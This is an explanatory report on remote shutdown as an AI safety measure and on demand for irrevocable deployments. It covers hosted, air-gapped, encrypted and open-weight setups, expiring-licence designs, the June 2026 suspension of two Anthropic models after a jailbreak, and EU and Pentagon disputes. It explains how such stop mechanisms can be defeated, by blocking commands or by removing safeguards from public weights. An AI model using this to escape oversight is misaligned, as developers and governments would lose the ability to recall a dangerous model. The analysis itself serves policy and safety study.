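# Demand for AI that no developer can switch off, and what it does to remote shutdown as a safety measure

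## What remote shutdown is and which deployments escape it

Remote shutdown is when someone outside a customer's premises stops an AI model that the customer is using. Anyone with enough computing power and a usable copy of a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the model. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly keep the weights of their most capable models on machines they own or rent, and customers send requests over a network. In these hosted deployments, the customer never has a copy of the weights, so the developer can stop the customer's use of the model at any moment by ending the service.

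Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on that power. If a model turns out after release to help people build weapons, or to act against its operators' instructions, the developer, or a government acting through it, takes the model offline. Buyers see the same power as a risk to themselves, especially since June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. Governments and companies increasingly want deployments that nobody outside can withdraw. If they get them, how much this weakens safety plans will depend on where the weights are stored, who holds the keys to them, and what the machine does when it receives no message from outside.

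### One request through a hosted model

Remote shutdown takes several forms. Access withdrawal stops a particular user, customer or country from using a model while everyone else carries on. A pause stops a model for a limited time. Rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one, so the service continues. Recall takes a version out of use everywhere it runs.

When a clerk in a tax office asks a hosted model to summarise a letter, the clerk's software sends the text to the developer's servers with a key that identifies the tax office's account. The servers check the key first, so the developer can withdraw access by disabling the account, and the request then returns an error. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an inventory of such measures from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a blocklist, which shuts out named users or groups, from an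 allowlist, which admits only named ones. With an allowlist, a developer can, for example, keep emergency services connected while cutting off everybody else. When the servers check the key, the developer can also cap the number of prompts per hour, which slows misuse without ending the service.

After the check, the servers select a model. The clerk's software requests it by name, and the developer decides which weights that name refers to. To roll back a model, the developer points the name to an older version, and the clerk may never notice. During a pause, the name refers to no model. O'Brien and colleagues list a stricter form of pause, a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves the model's return. In a recall, the developer removes the version from every route to it, and sometimes removes earlier versions too if nobody knows whether they share the fault. Microsoft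 withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, both before many other products had come to depend on them.

The choice of version also matters to buyers because even a beneficial update can change a model's recommendations, its typical errors and the requests it will process. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats this as a form of dependency for armed forces. It argues that a military user without a firm right to stay on a fixed version, or to return to an earlier one, has to accept whatever its supplier changes.

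The request then reaches the chips that do the computing. Whoever controls the building can cut power to the chips, which works even when the software has failed, and a developer can delete the weights to remove the model permanently. The answer passes through filters on the way back, and the developer may keep a record of the exchange. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model to study and counter attempts to bypass the safeguards. Such records matter for shutdown because a developer that cannot see misuse will rarely know that it has a reason to stop anything.

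Because the developer controls every step, it can act fast. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was disabling both models for everyone late that day.

Remote shutdown is somewhat more complicated for AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many successive requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on how the law can govern what agents do, cites the observation that stopping an agent may require a separate intervention on each sub-agent it has given work to. Recalling a hosted model stops every sub-agent that calls it at its next request, but sub-agents that run on other models continue.

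### Who can hold a switch

Others besides the developer may be able to shut a model down. A cloud company that hosts the model can turn off the machines or close the developer's account. A chip supplier ordinarily cannot disable a chip after selling it, but it could if the chip worked only with a licence that had to be renewed periodically. A government may have no switch of its own, but it can order any company under its jurisdiction that has one to use it.

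These powers are layered. The June order went to Anthropic, but enterprises that used the two models through major cloud platforms lost access at the same time. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey explain that the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, and neither the platforms nor their customers could do anything about it. The order restricted a running service, whereas older export controls restricted machines and blueprints, which stay where they are once delivered. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could likewise restrict future generations of its own firms' models, so changing supplier may only change which government holds this power over a buyer.

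The customer's own staff can also stop a model by blocking its use or cutting its power. This is a local stop, and it protects outsiders only when the customer wants to use it.

### Five deployments compared

The table lists the five common arrangements. An air-gapped deployment runs on the customer's own premises with no connection to outside networks, and an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. "Who can stop it" does not count the customer's freedom to stop using a hosted service.

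| Deployment | Who can stop it | How fast | Who sees its use | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer, its cloud host, or a government with power over either | Within hours | The developer | The developer, at will |
| Run in a cloud partner's regional data centre | The partner, the developer, or a government with power over either | Within hours | The partner; the developer if the contract allows it | The developer supplies new versions, the partner installs them |
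| On-premises with encrypted weights | The customer; also whoever issues the keys, if the machine needs fresh ones | At the next restart or renewal; no remote stop if the machine needs neither key nor renewal | The customer; the supplier only through a connection or shared logs | The supplier, with the customer's cooperation |
| Air-gapped | The customer | No remote stop, unless a permission expires | The customer | The customer, with files from the supplier |
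| Open-weight, on the user's own machines | Each operator, for its own copy | No remote stop | Each operator | Anyone, for their own copy |

A regional data centre protects buyers from remote shutdown less than they might hope. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with all its sites inside the EU, separated from its other regions and staffed by EU residents. *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay, counts this as real progress on where data stays and who runs the machines, but an American company still owns the stack. A customer with a contract, a local office and a carefully approved use would still have lost the two Anthropic models in June.

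Encrypted weights on the customer's premises are harder to classify, because whether the supplier can shut the model down depends on who controls the keys. The customer has the machine but cannot read the model on it. In *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for distributing closed models, each block of weights has its own encryption key, and the software can fetch keys from a remote service that checks the licence terms. The supplier can keep the model from loading by setting the service to withhold the keys. A copy already decrypted in memory would presumably run until the next restart, unless the software also checks for authorisation while it runs.

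Google offers its Gemini models for use on customers' own premises in two forms, which Sambi (2026) describes in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. One is connected, with Google managing the software over its lifetime, and the other is fully disconnected. Cirrascale (2026), a cloud company that supplies Gemini for on-premises use, advertises both. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the model sits only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes, and that a machine shuts itself off if it detects tampering. Both triggers are on the customer's site, so neither amounts to remote shutdown. Driggers did not explain how a machine reloads Gemini after a power cut. If reloading requires a key from Google, Google can stop the model by withholding the key, but only when the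 model next has to be reloaded. If it does not, nobody outside the site can stop the model, even if it is encrypted.

In a disconnected system, the customer also takes over updates and monitoring. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer hosts, controls and manages the system, and new software arrives on a portable drive with a checksum to confirm that nobody has altered the files. Google's on-premises software can log every call to the model, but without a connection, Google sees the log only if the customer hands it over.

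Open-weight models escape remote shutdown most completely. O'Brien and colleagues left them out of their inventory because the restrictions it lists are "largely unenforceable" for such models. The developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but copies that others already hold keep working. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to store lawfully obtained weights and maintain the capacity to run them, rather than rely on a distribution channel that a government may close. The capacity to run the weights costs more than storing them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a cloud company avoids this cost, but the company can cut off the service, as in other hosted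 deployments.

A deployment can also combine an air gap with open weights. In June 2026, Palantir, a US software company with large government contracts, introduced a system that runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on isolated government machines. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that US agencies can train the models on their own data and keep ownership of the results, including the weights. Such a deployment is about as far from remote shutdown as a buyer can get, because it has no supplier's key that could expire and no connection that could carry a shutdown command.

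### Legal and technical irrevocability

A deployment is irrevocable, in the sense that matters in an emergency, when no outside party has the technical means to stop it. If a contract forbids the supplier to stop a model but the supplier still can, the deployment is only legally irrevocable. A supplier may also keep the legal right to end a customer's use of a model but have no technical means of doing so.

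*Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes between revoking an agent's authority and technically deprovisioning the agent. Revocation is a legal act by which the person or company the agent works for ends its authority, while deprovisioning removes its access. In the system the paper proposes, revocation triggers deprovisioning by invalidating every credential derived from the revoked authority. Without that link, an agent can lose its authority and keep working.

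Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows that a developer can have a legal claim to limit how its model is used without the technical means to enforce it. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, on the ground that it was interfering improperly in how the military could use its technology. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports the company's answer, filed with a federal appeals court in April 2026, that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no kill switch. Anthropic's usage policy still forbade some uses, but by this account the company could neither detect a breach nor halt the model if it learned of one.

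The opposite is true of a customer whose model the developer hosts under a contract promising uninterrupted service. The developer can shut the model off, though it may then owe the customer damages, and a government order can oblige it to shut the model off despite the contract. For safety, the technical ability to stop a model matters more than the contractual right, since a right that takes a court and a cooperative customer to enforce is of little use in an emergency.

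### Stop signals and expiring permissions

If remote shutdown works by sending a machine a command to halt, a customer who keeps the machine on their own premises can prevent it. The machine runs by default and stops only if the command arrives. The command has to cross the customer's network, so the customer can block it by unplugging a cable or filtering the traffic. The machine cannot distinguish a blocked command from one that was never sent, so it keeps running.

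An expiring permission is cryptographically signed and lets a machine run only for a set time. The issuer stops the machine by not signing the next permission. A customer who blocks incoming messages also blocks the renewal, so the machine still stops when its current permission lapses. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can verify and enforce rules. They write in a footnote that a time-limited licence is "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device.

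The method doesn't need the owner's cooperation, but it needs hardware that the owner cannot defeat. The chip must have a clock or operation counter that nobody can reset, and it must reject forged permissions. It must also be impossible to move the weights to a chip that requires no licence, which rules the method out for a model whose weights are already public. Petrie and colleagues propose putting the chip and its guard processor in a sealed enclosure that wipes its secret keys when someone tampers with it. They think some version of this is feasible but say that several technical problems remain, so it is best read as a design, not a description of the chips now in data centres.

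No choice of permission length and renewal interval can also give a buyer months of independence while letting the developer stop a dangerous model by the evening. If a permission lasts *L* days and the customer renews it every *R* days, a model whose issuer decides between two renewals to refuse the next one will stop *L* − *R* to *L* days after that decision. With a 90-day permission renewed weekly, that takes 83 to 90 days. If a war or a broken cable cuts the customer off instead, the model keeps running for the same 83 to 90 days, because a refusal and an interruption have the same effect on the chip. A one-week permission renewed daily shortens both the wait for a shutdown and the protection against an outage to six or seven days.

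Petrie and colleagues suggest that their chips could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block themselves without it. The rule-setters could shorten or lengthen that interval. They also describe an opposite use of the same hardware, in which a developer places a model on chips that another state controls and gives that state "irrevocable private black box access". The state could then use the model permanently, but could not copy it, change it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues warn about approving any model irrevocably, since its full potential for misuse may become clear only long after deployment.

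### What an irrevocable deployment still needs from its suppliers

Even a buyer whose model nobody can stop still depends on others. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on building a fully open AI search agent, distinguishes between using someone else's model once and storing the result in a dataset, and needing continued access to that model. The report applies this distinction to training, but it also fits deployment. A buyer acquires the weights once but continues to need new versions, security fixes, replacement chips and technical support.

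New versions matter most to users whose opponents are improving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company network as the best model eighteen months earlier. A defender whose model was frozen over such a period would keep its abilities but fall behind attackers with newer models. They call a trailing national capability "a floor, not parity". They also note that much defensive work, such as sorting logs or deciding which patches to install first, does not need the newest model, so some users would hardly notice the lack of new versions for years.

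Security flaws are harder to fix on isolated machines. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, which are methods that broadly bypass a model's safeguards, and suspects that no provider can currently prevent every bypass. The developer of a hosted model can respond by changing its filters for all customers at once, but a customer with an isolated machine has to receive the fix on a drive and install it. If the supplier has withdrawn, or the customer distrusts the update, the model keeps running with a weakness that outsiders may already know how to exploit.

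Chips wear out, and few countries make their own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's survey of national programmes, the European Union's planned computing sites rely on imported accelerators, and the United Arab Emirates depends on American chips that come with export conditions. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects in an index from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. If suppliers refuse to sell more chips, the installed ones keep working, but capacity shrinks as they fail, and the customer cannot expand or move to a larger model.

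Support is the least visible of these needs, and a lack of it can cause problems the soonest. Google Cloud warns that its online support interface may be unavailable to air-gapped customers, who should ask their account manager instead. Driggers told VentureBeat that a Gemini appliance that has detected tampering has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. A false alarm would therefore take a server out of service, and the supplier could shut down that one server permanently by declining to return it.

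Suppliers of irrevocable deployments keep some bargaining power. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* lists suspending, narrowing, repricing and delaying access among a supplier's levers. The supplier can't suspend access to the model already running, but it can still narrow, reprice or delay whatever the customer needs next. These remaining levers are weak safety measures, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can refuse to send next year's version or a replacement server, but the flawed model keeps running with its full capabilities, possibly for years.

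## Why buyers want AI that no developer can withdraw

A buyer who wants a model that no developer can withdraw gives up automatic updates, takes on the work of running the model, and usually has to settle for a weaker one. Before June 2026, the main argument for accepting these drawbacks was the hypothetical risk that a foreign government would cut off a service its allies relied on. That month, the US government did this to two models three days after their release.

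### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend software against attack.

On Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone,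 including Americans. Its older models kept running.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its statement that evening, Anthropic objected that the letter lacked details of the security concern, that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

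Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government still lifted the controls after going through the report with the company. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The classifier stops it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

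Access came back in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide got that model back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Foreign partners who had used Mythos 5 were still waiting then. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove called the result an uneasy truce and noted that the government could still turn Anthropic's models off again whenever it saw fit, which was a risk for the company's planned stock market listing.

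### The reaction abroad and the EU's package

Foreign politicians mostly described the shutdown as a problem of dependence. Nolan (2026) collected their responses within four days of the order in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can end overnight. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology regulation at Oxford, said that Europeans had always known about the dependence "but never really felt" it.

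The European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside, according to its own institutions. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Some governments had begun to reduce their dependence before June. Germany, France and the Netherlands had taken Microsoft products off some public systems, and the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with a French one.

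Most of the politicians Nolan quotes wanted European models or shared European computing power. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a consortium with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Under these plans, Europeans or their partners could shut a model down, and a European developer could still recall a faulty model that it hosts. The plans therefore threaten safety plans less than readers might expect from the talk of kill switches.

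The European Commission had published its own plan, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. Its two main bills are a second Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission put the total investment at €422 billion over a decade but has not confirmed where the money would come from.

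The package is modest on public purchasing, the part that could do most to change what sovereign buyers, meaning governments that want control over the AI they depend on, get. According to Nolan, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said that the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future (Irion, 2026), examines the bill's four levels of assurance for cloud services. They conclude that the bill treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information-security risk and is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives.

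The Act is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, still listed it as legislation in progress. Several European groups support the proposal, but other groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

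Even the strictest standard would only partly protect a buyer from another order like June's, which reached customers through their cloud platforms. A rule about who owns and operates the data centre helps only if the model running there is European or the operator holds weights that the developer cannot disable.

### How Mistral sells permanence

Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, markets them by appealing to buyers' fear of losing access. It previewed Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. It trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres. In announcing the preview, Mistral told security teams that losing a capability during an incident can itself become a critical risk. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model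 is a hedge against lock-in*, that a company cannot risk defending itself with a model that "might disappear one day, or might be too limited". When Mistral published the weights, it promised customers that they could "own, customize, and control their AI".

The promise holds for a customer who downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines. The licence allows internal use, modification and further training without charge. But the model has a trillion parameters and needs a lot of hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that the standard version takes eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and a compressed version takes four GB300s, so most teams will need a data centre or a hosting company. Hosts that sell access to the model must get a licence from Mistral, so either Mistral or the host could presumably cut off a customer who rents it.

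The buyer also gets a weaker model. On the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis computes from many tests, Large 4 scored 26 at the end of October, against 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 each. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent, narrowly ahead of the other open models but behind Opus 5.5 at 46 per cent. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, judges Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China and about average overall.

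The same independence makes the model harder to correct. During the preview, Mistral noticed that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out that customers who run the weights themselves get such improvements only if they install a new version. They can also remove the existing safeguards. Mistral measured an average refusal rate of 96.6 per cent on malicious cyber requests, the highest among the open models it compared, but Maier notes that anyone can train this behaviour away once the weights are public.

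### Motives other than a shutdown

Some buyers would want their own copy even if no government ever issued another order. Developers retire old versions of hosted models, and Ortiz describes how a forced move, even to a more capable model, can cause a chain of failures in systems a company built around the old one. A customer with its own copy can finish testing a new model before switching to it, or keep the old one indefinitely.

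Buyers also complain about refusals, especially those who defend computer systems. To prove that a flaw is real, a defender often has to reproduce it, which looks much like an attack. On a test that asks models to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refuse the task. Maier rightly says that these scores partly reflect the companies' refusal policies and not only skill, but a defender who needs the task done cares little why a model refuses. On the wider Cyber Index, which also covers finding flaws, Large 4 trails two Chinese open models, according to Mistral's own chart. The June order made the refusal problem somewhat worse, because the classifier that got Fable 5 back online blocks ordinary debugging more often.

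Confidentiality matters most to banks, hospitals, law firms and government contractors. Anthropic concedes that its 30-day retention of Fable 5 data is a real drawback for customers. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, explains that a company running open weights inside its own firewall can process sensitive data without showing it to anyone. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, praised Large 4 in Mistral's announcement partly because it suits clients with strict rules on where data may go.

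Price is another reason. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $50 per million output tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Mistral charges $0.70 and $2.10 for Large 4, about a fourteenth and a twenty-fourth as much. Price per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. An average task from the Intelligence Index cost $2.06 with Large 4, $5.01 with GLM-5.3 and $0.60 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

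None of these four motives requires a deployment that no outsider can stop. A contract can guarantee a fixed version for some years. A developer can offer a less restricted model to vetted defenders, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 and as Mistral did during the preview of Large 4. Confidential work needs a model that runs on the customer's premises and sends no data out, but that model could still depend on a permission that expires. The low price of Large 4 is for hosted use. A developer can therefore keep the ability to recall a model and still meet much of the demand for on-premises and open-weight AI, but not the demand from buyers who fear the cutoff itself.

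### What buyers say and what they pay for

Politicians can call for sovereign AI without buying any, so spending is better evidence of demand. Mistral states in its August 2026 announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, that most of its customers run its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments". This is evidence of real use, but it is weak because Mistral gives no percentage or revenue figure, and a customer's cloud environment is usually rented from a company that can close the account. Mistral's customers are also not typical, because many chose the company for its open weights.

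Some of the products in the same announcement, however, leave customers dependent on Mistral. Mistral introduced hosted services that process data in a region the customer chooses, and a premium tier with guaranteed availability. It also began signing companies up for European Compute Units, multi-year commitments that give them access to data centres Mistral builds and runs. It plans up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. The chief executives of Amadeus, a travel technology company, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, gave supporting statements, but Mistral did not disclose what any customer had committed. These customers are buying a European host, and Mistral or a European government could still stop a model running there.

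Investors have also bet far more on the developers of closed, hosted models. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, about 40 times the $23.2 billion valuation at which Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise money in June. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Dotson that the company had raised roughly $6 billion in three years, while rivals had raised hundreds of billions. Valuations reflect many things besides where a model runs, but these investors evidently do not expect a mass move to models that customers keep for themselves.

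A large majority of AI use is probably hosted, though the exact share is hard to estimate. Download counts for open-weight models do not measure how often people run them, and many people use these models through a hosting company. Three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whereas few organisations own the hardware to run a trillion-parameter model. Google, Palantir and others now sell isolated systems, so they evidently expect some customers to pay for them, but launching a product is not evidence of sales. Demand for irrevocable AI looks real and concentrated in defence, security and critical public services, where a small number of deployments may matter a great deal for safety.

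### A buyer's calculation

Whether the fear of a cutoff justifies the expense depends on how likely, how long and how costly a cutoff would be. The figures that follow are illustrative, apart from the 19 days, which is how long Fable 5 was unavailable. Suppose that a company faces a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its hosted model for 19 days, and that each day costs it $2 million. Its expected loss is

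0.05 × 19 × $2 million = $1.9 million a year.

An on-premises open-weight model is worth having as a replacement if its extra running cost, plus whatever the company loses by using a weaker model, is less than the $1.9 million a year it saves. The loss from using a weaker model is the harder part to keep low. If a day without the original model costs $2 million because the model contributes that much per day, it contributes $730 million a year, and $1.9 million is only 0.26 per cent of that. A replacement that does the work even 1 per cent less well would cost the company $7.3 million a year, nearly four times what it saves. The 0.26 per cent is the same for a company of any size, because it equals 0.05 × 19 ÷ 365.

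A second hosted supplier is cheaper protection. Suppose switching takes one day, during which the company loses the full $2 million, and the substitute then works 10 per cent less well for the remaining 18 days because the company built its software around the first model. The cutoff would then cost $5.6 million instead of $38 million, and the expected yearly loss would fall to $0.28 million. The table adds assumed yearly costs of $0.3 million for keeping a second supplier ready and $1.5 million for running an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

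| Arrangement (illustrative, $ million a year) | Expected loss from cutoffs | Extra running cost | Loss from a weaker model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted supplier | 1.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Two hosted suppliers, never cut off together | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Two hosted suppliers, half of cutoffs hit both | 1.09 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.39 |
| One hosted supplier, own open-weight model as a standby | 0.28 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.78 |
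| Own open-weight model for everything | 0 | 1.50 | 7.30 | 8.80 |

The second supplier helps less if the same order could stop both. American developers all answer to the Commerce Department, so a buyer outside the United States may want the second supplier to be in another country. On these numbers, the company's own standby becomes the better choice once about three-quarters of cutoffs hit both suppliers. In the June cutoff, OpenAI's models stayed available, and so did Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic now sends requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few customers can have built anything essential on it, and most probably lost far less than $2 million a day. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would cost much more.

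The 5 per cent is a guess, because the June order was the first of its kind and one event is a poor basis for a yearly rate. At 1 per cent, the expected loss for a company with one supplier is $0.38 million, and at 20 per cent it is $7.6 million, which is still less than the cost of using the weaker model for everything. The length of the cutoff can matter more. If it lasted six months instead of 19 days, the expected loss at 5 per cent would be about $18 million, and the company's own model would cost less overall than a single hosted supplier, though still more than two suppliers that no single order can reach.

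Average losses are also the wrong guide for some buyers. An army that loses a targeting or defence system during a war can't make up the loss in quieter years, and a hospital may reasonably pay well above the expected loss to avoid a day when patients are harmed. For such buyers, a day's outage does many times more harm than the model does good on a normal day. If the harm is ten times the daily benefit, they could accept a model up to 2.6 per cent less useful, before counting the running cost. That is still small compared with the gap between Large 4 and the leading hosted models, although the gap in usefulness may be close to zero for simple, repetitive tasks.

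For most buyers, keeping a fallback model makes more sense than replacing the hosted one. It also does less damage to safety plans, because if a developer recalls a dangerous model, customers can switch to their fallback and the dangerous model still stops. The developer may find it easier to order a recall when it knows customers can keep working. The fallback can bring its own risks, particularly if it is an open-weight model with weak safeguards.

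### Whether the fear is justified

Nick Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, thinks Europeans have drawn the wrong lesson from the June order. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, argues that the order was a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had available. A White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering some of the country's most profitable companies to stop serving customers. The administration also knows that cutting off buyers drives them to competitors. In 2025, it relaxed limits on sales of Nvidia chips to China because it expected the restrictions to hand the market to Huawei.

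Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab sees a similar limit. He told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourages allies to depend less on American AI later. If officials in Washington agree, they have a reason to use that control rarely.

These arguments are good evidence against deliberate blackmail but much weaker reassurance for a buyer, who loses the service whatever the motive. By Reiners's account, the government cut off every foreign user without meaning to coerce anyone, so a buyer has to consider the chance of another hasty decision as well as a hostile one. The quick reversal is more comforting, since a government that corrects itself within three weeks does limited damage. Anthropic's promises to let officials test new models before release are also comforting, because they make another such surprise less likely,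 at least with that company.

The buyers' best reply is that they asked for assurances and did not get them. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Viola first asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models, but did not get even an informal one. France had dropped its objections to joining only after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips, so American officials were evidently willing to reassure Europeans about some things. G7 leaders also discussed special access for "trusted partners", but according to Reiners the controls on frontier models have only tightened since. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, has dismissed Europe's wish for technological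 sovereignty as backward and counterproductive.

Reiners accepts that Europe's search for alternatives is understandable in these circumstances, and wants Washington to guarantee access. Without a guarantee, a cautious buyer has to plan for a cutoff. A refusal to give one does not prove that a government intends to cut anyone off, because governments rarely give up a power they might need in an emergency. A long, deliberate cutoff of a friendly country still seems unlikely, but another short one, caused by a security scare, is easy to imagine.

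Reiners worries that buyers who want to escape American control will turn to Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and describes these as comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. They are not comparable on the Intelligence Index, which lists the Chinese open models at 32 or below and the best American models near 60. But they score higher than Mistral's models, and their lead may grow. At the end of October, Cornelißen reported that Moonshot was about to release an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that scored 67 per cent on a test of programming in a terminal, compared with 41 for Mistral's Large 4. European buyers who want the most capable model they can keep will therefore probably download a Chinese one, and no government or developer will be able to recall their copies if the model proves dangerous.

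## Government contracts that stop a developer from withdrawing a model

The US military has also come to see a developer's control over a model as a danger, though it has little reason to fear that Washington will cut off its AI. Its dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms and led to conflicting rulings from two federal courts. The Pentagon kept objecting even after Anthropic gave evidence that it could not switch off the copies the military was running.

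### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

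In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible in surveillance.

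At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a hazard and indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) points out that the military already relied on Claude for critical work such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and to keep its models available on its own terms "for as long as required", so it was not threatening a cutoff.

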